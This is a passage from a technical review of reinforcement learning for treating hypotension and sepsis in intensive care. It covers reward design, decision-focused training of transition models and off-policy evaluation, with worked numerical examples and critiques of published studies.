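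Hourly rewards for blood pressure avoid this problem, but blood pressure is only a proxy for what the patient needs. The earlier patient had a MAP of 57 mmHg, a cardiac output of 3 litres per minute and a resistance of 19 units. If a vasopressor raises her resistance to 26 units and her heart, pumping against it, manages only 2.6 litres per minute, her MAP rises to about 68 mmHg but blood flow to her organs falls by 13%. A reward based on MAP alone would score this as a complete success.

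Urine output and lactate are better indicators of blood flow, but staff measure them less often. In the synthetic hypotension records of *The Health Gym*, 37% of hours have a urine measurement and 3% have a lactate measurement. An hourly reward for lactate would therefore mostly be based on old results. If a treatment corrects a patient's lactate within two hours and the next blood test comes ten hours later, the algorithm credits whatever the staff were doing when the result changed. A reward for urine output could favor giving fluid to a patient whose lungs are filling up, because fluid can increase urine output.

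Hourly rewards also need a value for death. If each hour of low MAP scores −1 and the calculation stops at death, death scores the same as recovery, which is the same flaw as in a halt state worth zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent hypotension scores −10 in total, so death must score lower than −10. Positive rewards cause the opposite problem. If each hour of normal pressure scores 1, a patient stops accumulating reward when she leaves intensive care, unless the designer gives recovery its own value.

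### Organ-failure scores and mixtures

The SOFA score covers several organs and changes during a stay, so it looks like a reasonable compromise between rewarding survival and rewarding blood pressure. Wang and colleagues use a version of it as the reward for MedGym's simulated sepsis patients. The original score changes by whole points when a measurement crosses a threshold, so they smoothed the steps so that smaller improvements count. They left out blood clotting because too many values were missing. The liver component hardly varies for many patients because their bilirubin stays almost constant.

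A more serious difficulty is that SOFA measures circulatory failure partly by the vasopressor dose, so starting the drug immediately worsens the score, even if it helps the patient. MedGym's sepsis reward also subtracts a penalty for vasopressor use, and the simulated patient state does not include blood pressure. The physiological equations for these patients link the drug only to higher lactate and lower urine output, so any benefit must come from the neural network that corrects the equations. A policy could do well in this environment largely by withholding vasopressors, which would be poor evidence for withholding them in a hospital.

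Many designers combine several measures in a weighted sum. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, compared seven such rewards on the same 14,012 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using a model-free method with hourly steps. Some of the measures came from the criteria for diagnosing sepsis. Two more, the oxygen pressure in arterial blood and the prothrombin time (how long blood takes to clot), were the most important for mortality in a separate analysis of the records.

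| Changes that the reward scores | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| MAP and lactate | 17.2% |
| Blood oxygen and clotting time | 14.7% |
| SOFA and a short bedside version of it | 14.5% |
| Both SOFA scores, MAP and lactate | 14.1% |
| Both SOFA scores, blood oxygen and clotting time | 13.9% |
| All of these measures | 12.2% |
| MAP, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time | 11.3% |
| Clinicians' treatment | 14.5% |

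The estimated mortality rates differ by up to almost six percentage points, although the patients and the learning method are the same. The pair of measures closest to a hypotension reward, MAP and lactate, did worst. Yu and Huang made these estimates retrospectively by converting each policy's expected return into a mortality rate, so the ranking is less certain than the 95% margins of about half a percentage point suggest. They also warn that short-term indicators may not track mortality.

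The form of the reward may be part of the problem. It applies the tanh function to each hourly change, which limits the score to between −1 and 1. If a patient's MAP drops by 20 mmHg in one hour and then rises by 5 mmHg in each of the next four, the drop scores about −1 and each rise about +1, with changes measured in mmHg. The net reward for this episode of hypotension is therefore about 3 before weighting and discounting. The reward is also the same for a rise from 80 to 100 mmHg as for a rise from 50 to 70.

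Overall, the learned policies gave 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the clinicians, whereas the AI Clinician, built from the same database, recommended more vasopressor. The reward alone can't explain this disagreement, because the two studies also differ in their methods and time steps. In Yu and Huang's data, the clinicians' most frequent action was a high dose of both treatments, but in the AI Clinician's records, most patients received little or no vasopressor. This suggests that the two teams prepared the data very differently.

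### MedGym's reward for hypotension

For hypotension, Wang and colleagues wrote a reward with a ceiling on the credit for blood pressure:

$$r = r_{\text{MAP}} - 0.8\,u^2 - 0.5\,\max(0,\ \text{lactate} - 2)$$

Here $u$ is the vasopressor dose as a fraction of the maximum, and lactate is in mmol/L. The pressure term $r_{\text{MAP}}$ is 1 for any MAP from 65 to 80 mmHg. Outside that range it is $1 - (d/12.5)^2$, where $d$ is the distance from the range in mmHg, and it never falls below −2.

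If the reward kept rising with pressure, the maximum dose could look best for every patient. The flat section removes the incentive to keep raising the dose, and the term falls above 80. The vasopressor penalty grows with the square of the dose because the drug's harms grow faster than the dose. Too much vasopressor can also deprive the gut of blood and raise lactate, so the reward subtracts a penalty when lactate exceeds 2 mmol/L.

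The woman with pneumonia, with a MAP of 57 and a lactate of 3.5, scores 0.59 for pressure and −0.75 for lactate. Raising her MAP to 65 would add 0.41 to the reward each hour. Leaving aside later effects, that justifies a vasopressor dose of up to 72% of the maximum. If her MAP were 62, the gain would be only 0.06, which would justify a dose of up to 27%. Treating a small shortfall less aggressively seems clinically reasonable. The reward is harder to defend at very low pressures, because the pressure term reaches its minimum at about 43 mmHg. Raising a MAP of 30 to 40 therefore adds no immediate reward, although that patient is in far more danger. The reward also has no term for death.

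Some of the policies also had to satisfy a separate limit on harm. A safety cost from 0 to 5 covers MAP above 85, raised lactate, low urine output and low blood oxygen, and the training algorithm increases the weight on this cost until its average is at most 0.8. Limiting the average still allows severe episodes. For example, a policy would meet the limit if one hour in every five had a cost of 4 and the other four had none.

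In tests on ten simulated patients with fixed decision times, a policy trained on a model of the whole group produced an average MAP of 78 mmHg, compared with 69 for policies trained on each patient's own model. Although the group policy's average was within the target range, its patients spent only 53% of the time at 65 mmHg or above, compared with 78% under the individual policies. Their average lactate was also higher, at 3.6 mmol/L compared with 1.9. The group policy probably raised pressure too far in some patients and left others hypotensive, since average MAP varied much more between its patients. A test on ten simulated patients can't establish how often this would happen in a hospital, but the result is a reason for designers to check time below 65 mmHg as well as average pressure.

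### Blood pressure and kidney injury during surgery

The reward in *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines blood pressure with an outcome that matters to patients, acute kidney injury in the three days after an operation. The researchers used records of 50,021 major operations at the University of Florida and a model-free method that chose doses of fluid and vasopressor every 15 minutes. The reward is +15 if the patient does not develop kidney injury and −15 otherwise, with 1.75 subtracted for each 15-minute interval of hypotension. An interval counts as hypotensive if MAP is below 65 mmHg or 20% below the patient's usual level, which allows for people who normally have high blood pressure.

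The balance between these two goals depends on how often the reward counts the kidney term. If it counts once, the penalty for kidney injury equals the penalty for 17 hypotensive intervals, about the length of an average operation in the study. But Adiyeke and colleagues describe counting it only at the end of surgery as an alternative they tried, which implies that their main version counts it at every step. In that case the penalty for kidney injury is 30 per interval, and hypotension hardly matters. The reward would then mostly reflect which patients were prone to kidney injury before the operation. That would fit their finding that chronic illness and age influenced the network more than any other variable.

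The alternative also gave 3 points for each interval with normal pressure and took away 3 for abnormal pressure or a sudden change. Under this reward, higher returns were associated with more kidney injury. A plausible reason is that long operations can earn more points and probably carry more risk to the kidneys. Eight hours of stable pressure earn 96 points and two hours earn 24, while kidney injury makes a difference of only 30. The researchers dropped this version partly because of the association with kidney injury and partly because its doses were less like the physicians'.

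Their main policy matched the physicians' vasopressor dose in 69% of intervals and chose a lower dose in 21%. Because the researchers considered similarity to physicians when choosing the reward, this agreement is weak evidence that the policy is sound. At least half of the intervals involved no vasopressor, which makes agreement easier. Kidney injury was least common among patients whose doses were close to those the policy recommended, but confounding by indication could produce the same pattern, because patients who need unusual doses tend to be sicker.

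The 2025 preprint *Learning optimal treatment strategies for intraoperative hypotension using deep reinforcement learning* states the kidney reward with the wrong sign, as +15 if injury occurs. This was almost certainly a writing error, because patients with kidney injury had lower returns in its results, and the published article corrects it. The same error in the code would have trained a policy to cause kidney injury. Plotting returns against outcomes, as the researchers did, is a quick way to catch such an error.

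### Inferring the reward from clinicians' decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning avoids asking anyone for numbers. It starts with recorded decisions and searches for a reward that would make them good choices. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, used it to infer what clinicians were aiming for when they took patients off ventilators and chose sedative doses. Yu and Huang used it to set the weights in their sepsis rewards. A common version assumes that clinicians choose better actions more often:

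$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_w(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_w(s,a')}}$$

$Q_w$ is the score of an action under a reward with weights $w$, and $\beta$ describes how consistently clinicians pick the highest-scoring action. The algorithm tries different weights, recalculates the scores and favours weights that make the recorded decisions more probable.

Many rewards can explain the same decisions. In the two-state example, suppose staff always treat low MAP. If they always choose the best action, this shows only that they set the drug's hourly penalty below 0.59, so 0.1 and 0.5 fit equally well. If they treat low MAP 80% of the time, the inferred penalty depends on how much of the variation the designer attributes to inconsistency.

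According to *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (2026), the method assumes clinicians act optimally or nearly so, and needs records that cover enough of their decisions. Unrecorded information breaks the first assumption. In the earlier example, where the doctor withheld fluid because of an unrecorded heart scan, the algorithm may infer that she considers fluid very harmful. A policy computed from that reward could then withhold fluid from a dehydrated patient with a healthy heart. An inferred reward is more useful as a check. For example, if it gives normal blood pressure a negative value, the designer should look for a missing variable or a timing error.

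### One hypotension problem under three rewards

*Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* tested how much the policy depended on the reward. The study reduced the MIMIC-III records to 33 groups of situations in which clinicians had treated similar patients differently, then used value iteration with a discount factor of 0.98 to compute a policy under each of three rewards. The first reward scored MAP and urine output at each step, the second depended on the proportion of patients who died after a given treatment in a given group, and the third was 1 for patients who were alive at the end and 0 for those who died.

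The recommendations changed slightly with the reward but mostly stayed close to what clinicians had done. In retrospective evaluation, the MAP and urine policy scored −0.93 and the other two −0.94, compared with −1.11 for the clinicians. A reward of 0 or 1 can't produce negative scores, so the researchers must have evaluated the survival policy with a different reward, probably the one for MAP and urine. If so, the survival policy did almost as well on blood pressure and urine output as the policy designed for them. The scores don't show whether aiming for blood pressure instead of survival would lead to more deaths.

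The researchers interpret the similarity as evidence that their method is robust, but the way they set up the problem would probably also make the policies similar. They allowed an action only if clinicians had used it for at least 20 similar patients, and clinicians gave no treatment in about 80% of the recorded states. This leaves the policies little room to differ, so they can agree even if their rewards conflict. The three policies also share a transition model, so an error in it could affect all of them.

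Confounding by indication affects the second reward as well as the transition model, and can make vasopressors count as harmful.

### Testing a range of rewards

Computing the policy for only one set of reward weights doesn't show how much the policy depends on them. The designer can work out a plausible range of weights with clinicians, compute the policy throughout that range and report where the advice changes.

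The first step is to turn the weights into questions that clinicians can answer. An intensivist could be asked, "How many hours on this dose of norepinephrine would you accept to spare this patient an hour at a MAP of 57?" The question is difficult, but it concerns something she knows about, whereas a choice between vasopressor penalties of 0.2 and 0.5 would mean nothing to her. Her answer may depend on the patient, for example on whether he has poor circulation in his legs, and the reward should then include that condition. Patients' views matter too, and *PiPrO* describes methods for asking both doctors and patients to weigh effectiveness against side effects and cost.

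Several clinicians should answer separately, because an average would hide their disagreement. Suppose their answers put the hourly penalty for using the drug anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Before computing any policies, the designer should commit to testing that range, along with different discount factors and at least one reward of a different kind, such as survival. Otherwise, the designer might choose weights because the resulting treatments look familiar.

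Recomputing the policy is quick with a small transition model, provided that the model is accurate enough for every reward in the range, which a designer can also make an aim of training. Take the earlier invented records, in which the vasopressor raised recovery from 40% to 70% in mildly ill patients and from 10% to 30% in severely ill ones. If severity stays the same and the other numbers are those of the two-state example, the formula for the break-even cost gives these results:

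| Hourly cost of the vasopressor | Mild illness | Severe illness |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.49 | Treat | Treat |
| 0.49 to 0.64 | Wait | Treat |
| Above 0.64 | Wait | Wait |

Over the clinicians' range of 0.2 to 0.6, the policy always recommends treating severely ill patients, but its advice for mildly ill patients changes at 0.49. The designer should report this along with the number of patients in each group, because a policy whose advice changes for half of patients depends much more on the choice of reward than one whose advice changes for 2%.

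Errors in the transition model shift these boundaries. Among mildly ill patients, 14 of the 20 treated recovered, so the 95% confidence interval for the 70% recovery rate runs from 46% to 88%. Even if the recovery rate without treatment is exactly 40%, the break-even cost for these patients could lie anywhere between about 0.09 and 0.79. That interval contains the clinicians' whole range and extends beyond it, so for mild illness there is too little data to choose between the options, even if the clinicians agree on a cost. In such states the software should present both options without ranking them, or give no advice.

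## Training the model for good decisions instead of accurate forecasts

Designers usually fit a transition model to predict patients' next states as accurately as possible, then compute a policy from it. This works if the model has the right form and the records are plentiful, because the fitted probabilities will be close to the true ones, which give the best policy under any reward. But a model that is too simple will get some predictions wrong, and fitting it for accuracy doesn't account for which errors change a treatment.

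In the earlier invented example, norepinephrine raises MAP by 10 mmHg at a dose of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, by 15 at 0.3 and by 16 at 0.6. The designer models this with a straight line through zero. Suppose a patient has a MAP of 57 mmHg, and the policy gives the smallest of these doses that the line predicts will raise MAP to the target. The target is normally 65 mmHg, but 71 for a patient who usually has high blood pressure.

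| Rise predicted per 0.1 of dose | Typical error of the line | Dose for a target of 65 | Dose for a target of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 mmHg (most accurate line) | 5 mmHg | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 mmHg | 27 mmHg | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 15 mmHg | 46 mmHg | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Correct dose | | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The most accurate line leads to too high a dose at both targets. The line with a slope of 10 is five times less accurate and predicts an impossible rise of 60 mmHg at the highest dose, but it leads to the right dose at both targets.

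Decision-focused learning looks for a model of this second kind. It selects the model whose policy earns the highest return, however poor the forecasts. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, such as the slope of the line, the two ways of fitting are

$$\theta_{\text{accurate}} = \arg\max_\theta \sum \log T_\theta(s' \mid s, a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta_{\text{decision}} = \arg\max_\theta J(\pi_\theta)$$

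Here $T_\theta(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability the model assigns to a recorded next state, and the sum over all records is the log-likelihood. $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy according to the model, and $J$ is the return this policy would achieve on real patients.

*Learning MDPs from Features* (Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to sequences of decisions and cites findings that it can improve decisions and help with unfamiliar tasks. It can also fail on unfamiliar tasks. Any line with a slope of 8 or more picks the right dose for a target of 65, so training on that target alone can't distinguish a slope of 10 from a slope of 15. With a slope of 15, a patient who needs a MAP of 71 gets a dose that raises her MAP only to 67.

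### POPCORN: accuracy with a minimum return

*POPCORN*, by Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, keeps accuracy as the goal but rejects models whose policies perform badly. In practice, the researchers maximise a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, V(\pi_\theta)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the log-likelihood and $V$ the estimated return. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary fitting, and a very large $\lambda$ ignores the forecasts.

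The model's five hidden states make the policy depend on a set of probabilities. If $b_t(k)$ is the probability that the patient is in state $k$ at hour $t$, the update after treatment $a_t$ and new measurements $o_{t+1}$ is

$$b_{t+1}(k) \propto p(o_{t+1} \mid k, a_t) \sum_j P(k \mid j, a_t)\, b_t(j)$$

The sum carries the old probabilities forward, and the first factor raises the probability of states that fit the new measurements.

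The researchers first tested the method on a standard puzzle with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the safe door earns 1 point, opening the other loses 5, and listening loses 0.1. In their version, listening gives two readings, a noisy clue to which door is safe and a more precise but irrelevant one. Describing both takes four hidden states, but the model had only two. Ordinary fitting uses them for the irrelevant reading, because modeling a precise signal raises the likelihood more. *POPCORN* learned a much better policy, even when the clue was missing 80% of the time. Intensive care data have the same imbalance, since heart rate readings far outnumber lactate results, whether or not heart rate matters more for treatment.

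In another version, the model assumed the wrong distribution for the readings. Ordinary fitting had a better average log-likelihood than *POPCORN* (−0.76 compared with −0.92), but its policy scored −0.57, while *POPCORN*'s scored 0.50. On a sepsis simulator with 1,440 true states, the ordinary model's policy barely beat random treatment. Policies from the decision-focused models did better but were still far from the best possible.

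For hypotension, the policy chose among 20 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses each hour. The reward was 1 if the next mean arterial pressure was at least 65 mmHg and fell to 0 at 30 mmHg, with more tolerance of low pressure in patients who were passing enough urine. At first, the estimated returns varied too much to be usable, so the researchers prohibited any treatment that clinicians chose less than 3% of the time and added a penalty for a small effective sample size. The penalty uses the total effective sample size over up to 71 hourly estimates, so it can stay low when there is ample data for the early hours but almost none for the late ones.

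*POPCORN* had a higher estimated return than ordinary fitting and a much higher likelihood than training on return alone. In forecasts up to 12 hours ahead, ordinary fitting was the most accurate, and *POPCORN* was often nearly as accurate when $\lambda$ was small. The return-only model's errors for MAP and urine output were several orders of magnitude larger. The ordinary model's five states overlapped so much that its policy recommended similar treatment for most patients.

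The researchers then kept the patient dynamics fixed and computed new policies for a reward based on lactate. The ordinary model and *POPCORN* performed reasonably well, while the return-only model did much worse. Based on estimated returns, the researchers conclude only that the learned treatment policy may be as good as the clinicians' or slightly better.

### Choosing a model that works for several rewards

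Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues argue in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* that an approach like this can still fail if the new reward is very different from the one used in training. Many models yield the same return under one reward, so their "robust" method looks among those models for one that also yields high returns under other rewards.

They combine two basic rewards as $R_w = wR_1 + (1-w)R_2$, where the weight $w$ expresses the clinician's preference. Training then solves

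$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P(w)}\big[J_w(\theta)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\bar w}(\theta) \ge \delta$$

$J_w(\theta)$ is the return under weight $w$ of the policy that is best for that weight according to the model. $\bar w$ is the weight used in training, $\delta$ is the lowest acceptable return under $\bar w$, and $P(w)$ is the probability distribution over the weights that clinicians might want later. (The paper prints a minimum instead of a maximum, but its algorithm maximises.) Sharma and colleagues give all weights in the range equal probability, because clinicians can usually state reasonable limits but not how likely each preference is.

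The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pick evenly spaced weights across the range and start from an initial transition model.
2. For each weight, compute the best policy according to the current model.
3. Calculate the return of each policy under the true dynamics.
4. Change the model's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the average return, counting the training weight more heavily.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the scores settle.

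Step 4 requires knowing how a small change in the model would alter the best policy. Sharma and colleagues calculate this by implicit differentiation, which uses the condition that the policy is optimal, so they don't have to retrace the whole planning calculation.

The objective is an average, so a model can score well overall and still do badly at one end of the range. If that end represents frail patients who tolerate vasopressors poorly, the average hides the harm to them. A hospital would also need to see the lowest return in the range.

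A simulated navigation task illustrates the method. An agent starts at zero on two scales, and each step moves it 1.5 units along the first or 5 units along the second. The first reward is 5 per step as long as the agent is no further than 2.5 on the first scale, and −1 beyond that. The second reward grows with the position on the second scale up to 13, then drops to −201. The model has to use one step length for both scales, so it can't predict movement accurately on both.

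Fitting for accuracy gives a step length of 3.25, the average of 1.5 and 5. Training on the first reward gives about 1.5, since the second scale doesn't affect that reward. Two steps along the second scale take the agent to 10, and a third takes it over the edge to 15. The model with a step length of 1.5 predicts that the third step will end at 11.5, short of the edge, whereas any model with a step length above 3 predicts the fall. The accurate model's 3.25 is just long enough to predict it, which probably explains why that model did better than the single-reward model when the second reward received up to a fifth of the weight. The robust model came close to the best return that a single step length allows, and lost almost nothing under the first reward. A hypotension model trained only on blood pressure could similarly misjudge how fast fluid collects in the lungs.

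### Prediction errors in the cancer simulator

The next test used a simulator of low-grade glioma, a brain tumour, treated with the drug temozolomide. At each step the policy either gives the drug or withholds it. One reward counts tumour shrinkage and the other penalises the drug's concentration. Sharma and colleagues trained with a weight of 0.75 on shrinkage and tested with weights from 0.5 to 1. They used linear models throughout. The table gives the root mean squared error of the models' forecasts.

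| Forecast | Fitted for accuracy | Trained on one reward | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug concentration | 0.142 | 3.936 | 1.699 |
| Growing tumour tissue | 0.873 | 3.476 | 2.358 |
| Dormant tumour tissue | 6.804 | 7.527 | 7.412 |
| Damaged dormant tissue | 5.193 | 5.917 | 5.298 |

The robust model's error in predicting drug concentration was 12 times that of the accurate model, but its policies were better. With treatment limited to four to six doses, they reduced tumour diameter by about 35%, compared with 20% for the single-reward model. For patients who could tolerate more side effects, both models' policies reduced it by about 50%. The robust model also kept 95% of the single-reward model's return on the training reward, even with no minimum set for that reward.

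The coefficients suggest how a wrong model can produce a better policy. In the accurate model, the next drug concentration correctly depends on the current concentration and whether the patient gets a dose. In the robust model, concentration also rises as treatment goes on, whatever the dose. When the reward penalises concentration, this error makes late doses look more harmful, so the policy gives fewer of them, as it would under a stronger penalty. The single-reward model has the opposite error, and its policy gives the drug more freely.

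### The hypotension experiment

Sharma and colleagues then used 5,939 stays from MIMIC-IV, with 2,000 for training, 1,500 for validation and 2,439 for testing. They described each patient with four measurements:

- MAP, either below 70 mmHg or not
- Blood oxygen relative to the oxygen in the air the patient breathes, either below 200 or not
- The Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores consciousness from 3 to 15, either below 12 or not
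- Creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in three levels divided at 1.9 and 4.9 mg/dL

These make 24 states, and the four actions are the same as in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The researchers filled in missing values with the previous result or, if there was none, the next one, so some early states contain results that were not yet available.

Both basic rewards start at 60. The first loses 10 for low MAP and 10 for each level of raised creatinine, while the second loses 10 for poor oxygenation and 10 for reduced consciousness. Training used only the first reward. Value iteration computed the policies, which could not use any action with a probability below 3% in the training data. A table in the supplement reverses the consciousness levels, which would make the second reward favour coma, but the main text suggests this is a misprint.

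As the weight shifted towards oxygenation and consciousness, the estimated return of the single-reward model fell sharply. The model fitted for accuracy changed less but had low returns throughout, and the robust model had the highest overall. For comatose patients, the researchers set the weight on blood pressure and kidney function at 0.25, and the robust model again did best. They also show one such patient for whom its policy matched the clinicians' decision to give a vasopressor alone shortly before consciousness improved. This single case doesn't show that the policy caused or would cause the improvement.

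The paper plots the returns as curves, scaled to the clinicians' return, without effective sample sizes. Readers therefore cannot judge how many patients support the estimates at each weight.

The experiment also leaves out the trade-offs that matter most in treating hypotension. Neither reward includes death, fluid overload or the harms of vasopressors, so the robust model has not been tested across the range of views clinicians hold on how heavily to weigh those vasopressor harms. The states are so coarse that patients with MAPs of 45 and 69 count as the same, and a treatment that raises MAP from 45 to 69 earns no reward.

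### Can clinicians still inspect the model?

Sharma and colleagues chose simple models so that a clinical expert could spot relationships that make no sense. Yet in the hypotension data, the robust model learned some transitions opposite to the recorded averages. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to missing history. In the records, the outlook for an untreated patient who is currently in the healthiest state depends on whether she was healthy or very sick one step earlier. The 24 states can't express that difference, so training adjusts the probabilities to get good decisions despite it.

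The researchers present this as a strength, and it may be one for the return, but it weakens the case for inspection. In a model fitted for accuracy, a prediction that MAP falls after staff start norepinephrine is a sign of a timing error or confounding. In the robust model, the same prediction could be a useful correction for missing history, an error in the records, or a quirk that happened to raise the estimated return. A clinician reading the table can't tell which of these explains the prediction.

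Adding the previous MAP to the state would raise the number of states from 24 to 48, which is still few enough to fit the model by counting. The designer can also fit an accurate model alongside the robust one and ask clinicians to review every state where the two recommend different treatments.

A slightly more flexible model may be enough. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021), which prepared its hypotension data as Futoma and colleagues did, inferred rewards from clinicians' decisions. A linear reward model implied that patients are better off with lower blood pressure and less consciousness. An additive model, which fits a separate curve to each variable and is still readable, correctly gave greater consciousness a higher reward. The study modeled rewards rather than transitions, but the difficulty is similar, because a model that is too rigid can reverse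 a relationship.

### What the theory assumes

Step 3 of the algorithm requires the policy's return under the true dynamics. In the navigation and cancer tests, a simulator supplied it, although anyone with a perfect simulator could also compute policies in it directly. A hospital has no such simulator, so for the hypotension patients, Sharma and colleagues replaced the true return with an off-policy estimate from the training records.

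Training compares many models and keeps one whose estimated return is high, so it favours models whose estimates are too high by chance, just as planning favours doses whose benefits are overestimated. The 3% limit only partly protects against this. If the policy always recommends an action that clinicians chose 3% of the time, a patient who received it counts 33 times in the estimate, and one who received two such actions in a row counts about 1,100 times. *POPCORN* needed a penalty for small effective samples to get usable estimates, and the robust method as described has none. Confounding by indication can also distort the estimate, and training then fits the model to the distortion.

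*Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith, 2024) proposes training objectives for cases where data are limited or the inputs predict the outcome only loosely. Hospital records have both problems, but the paper covers predictions that feed into an optimisation problem, not sequences of treatments.

The theorem for the robust method is also weaker than it appears. It limits how far the model's action scores can be from the true ones. For the single-reward model, under a weight other than its training weight, the limit is $\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 90, but no score can exceed 10, so it is uninformative. For the robust model, the limit is $\epsilon_w/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon_w$ is the model's largest error in one step of the Bellman calculation under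 weight $w$. But this formula holds for any model with its own $\epsilon_w$, including the single-reward one.

The theorem therefore doesn't prove that robust training is better. The supporting evidence comes from a simulated problem with 20 states, in which both models were trained at a weight of 0.2. For weights above 0.8, the formula's upper bound on the robust model's error was lower than the single-reward model's actual error.

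### Using clinicians' choices to correct the model

Later work from the same group takes a different approach. Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, assume that clinicians usually choose well and use their choices as evidence about how patients respond. They look for the transition model closest to the recorded counts that satisfies two conditions in every recorded state:

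$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a') \ge \epsilon \quad \text{if clinicians used } a \text{ but never } a'$$

$$|Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{if they used both}$$

Treatments that clinicians used must score clearly higher than those they avoided, and treatments they used in the same state must score about the same as each other. Staying close to the counts ties the model more tightly to the data than training on return does.

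On hypotension records from MIMIC-IV with the same four measurements, a model based only on counts broke these conditions 61 times. It preferred a treatment that clinicians considered acceptable, judging by their choices, in 52% of states. Imposing the conditions raised that share to 100%. When Benac and colleagues changed the reward, the share was 58% without the conditions and 97% with them.

The conditions largely guarantee the 100%. The counted model was also easy to beat. When an action has no data, that model gives every possible next state equal probability, which makes an untried treatment look promising for a very ill patient. Forbidding treatments that clinicians never used would remove this error too, but the comparison included no counted model with that restriction. The results under a changed reward are harder to interpret because nobody knows which treatments would be right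 for these patients under the new reward.

The method's assumption also limits it. If staff routinely gave too much fluid, the model has to predict that fluid helps. If the state omits severity, as in the earlier table of 200 patients, clinicians will appear to treat some patients and wait with others in the same state. The second condition then forces the two options to score about the same, even though treatment was better for every patient.

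A second version of the method may be more useful for judging when to trust a policy. It generates thousands of transition models that satisfy the conditions and are plausible given the data, then measures how much value the policy from one model loses when used in another. In simulations, larger losses were associated with worse performance under a new reward. A hospital could run this check before changing the reward weights, and refit the model or gather more data if the loss is large.

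Hidden confounding needs a separate remedy. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) replaces the recorded transition averages with a corrected model designed to give consistent plans despite an unrecorded factor. In a synthetic clinical task, the corrected model predicted the distribution of patient states more accurately than a model based on averages from the second step onwards. The test does not show whether hospital records contain enough information to make the correction.

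Patients may also respond differently from those in the records, whatever reward the clinicians prefer. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) train policies to withstand measurement errors and changes in how the disease progresses. In a prostate cancer simulator calibrated to clinical data, this protection barely reduced performance when the measurements were accurate and the disease progressed as expected. The method of Sharma and colleagues assumes that patients respond in the same way wherever the model is used, so it gives no protection when a model fitted mainly to patients with sepsis is used to treat patients with heart failure.

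## Estimating from old records how well a policy would do

Decision-focused training needs an estimate of a policy's return at every step, and designers who train in other ways need one at the end, before a hospital decides whether to test the policy in a trial. Off-policy evaluation estimates that return from records of patients whom clinicians treated using their own judgment. Most of those patients did not receive the treatment the new policy would have given them, so every method has to make assumptions about how they would have fared under it.

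### Running the policy in its own model

The easiest method is to simulate patients in the transition model, treat them as the policy recommends and average their returns. The designer can run as many of these simulated courses, or roll-outs, as they like, at any length, so the estimate has almost no random error, but it is correct only if the model is correct.

A policy computed from a model will nearly always do well in that model. In the earlier example of 25 equally good doses, the best-looking dose had an estimated success rate of about 72%, although its true rate was 50%. If the designer simulates a million patients on that dose, the result will again be about 72%, with a very narrow confidence interval. The simulation can't reveal the error because it uses the same wrong estimate that made the planner choose the dose.

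*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this error can be. The study used data from 19,275 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III and, like the AI Clinician, scored survival as 100 and death as −100. After discounting, the actual mortality of 21% corresponds to a value of about 30, and zero mortality to about 50. The model's estimate for its own policy was about 70. To reach that value, the policy would have to save every patient and also cut the average stay roughly in half.

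Evaluating the policy in a second model, fitted to different patients, removes much of the error due to chance. Confounding and timing errors remain, because the second model learns them too. A simulator that draws on other sources of knowledge is better. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a ventilator policy on "digital twins", interactive simulations of patients with respiratory failure. Twins based on physiology or trial results could expose an error in the records, but twins fitted to the same records would probably share it.

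### Weighting the patients whose treatment matched

Importance sampling needs no model of how patients respond. It uses the recorded patients whose treatment agreed with the new policy, and counts each of them several times to make up for the others. Patient $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_e$ is the policy under evaluation and $\pi_b$ the clinicians' behaviour policy. With $N$ patients and returns $R_i$, the estimated value is

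$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i R_i$$

Suppose clinicians give a vasopressor with probability 0.2 each hour, and the new policy always gives it. Each treated hour multiplies a patient's weight by 1/0.2 = 5, and a single untreated hour reduces the weight to zero. With 10,000 patients, the expected numbers are:

| Hours of treatment | Patients who match the policy | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
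| 1 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 2 | 400 | 25 |
| 3 | 80 | 125 |
| 5 | 3 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 9.8 million |

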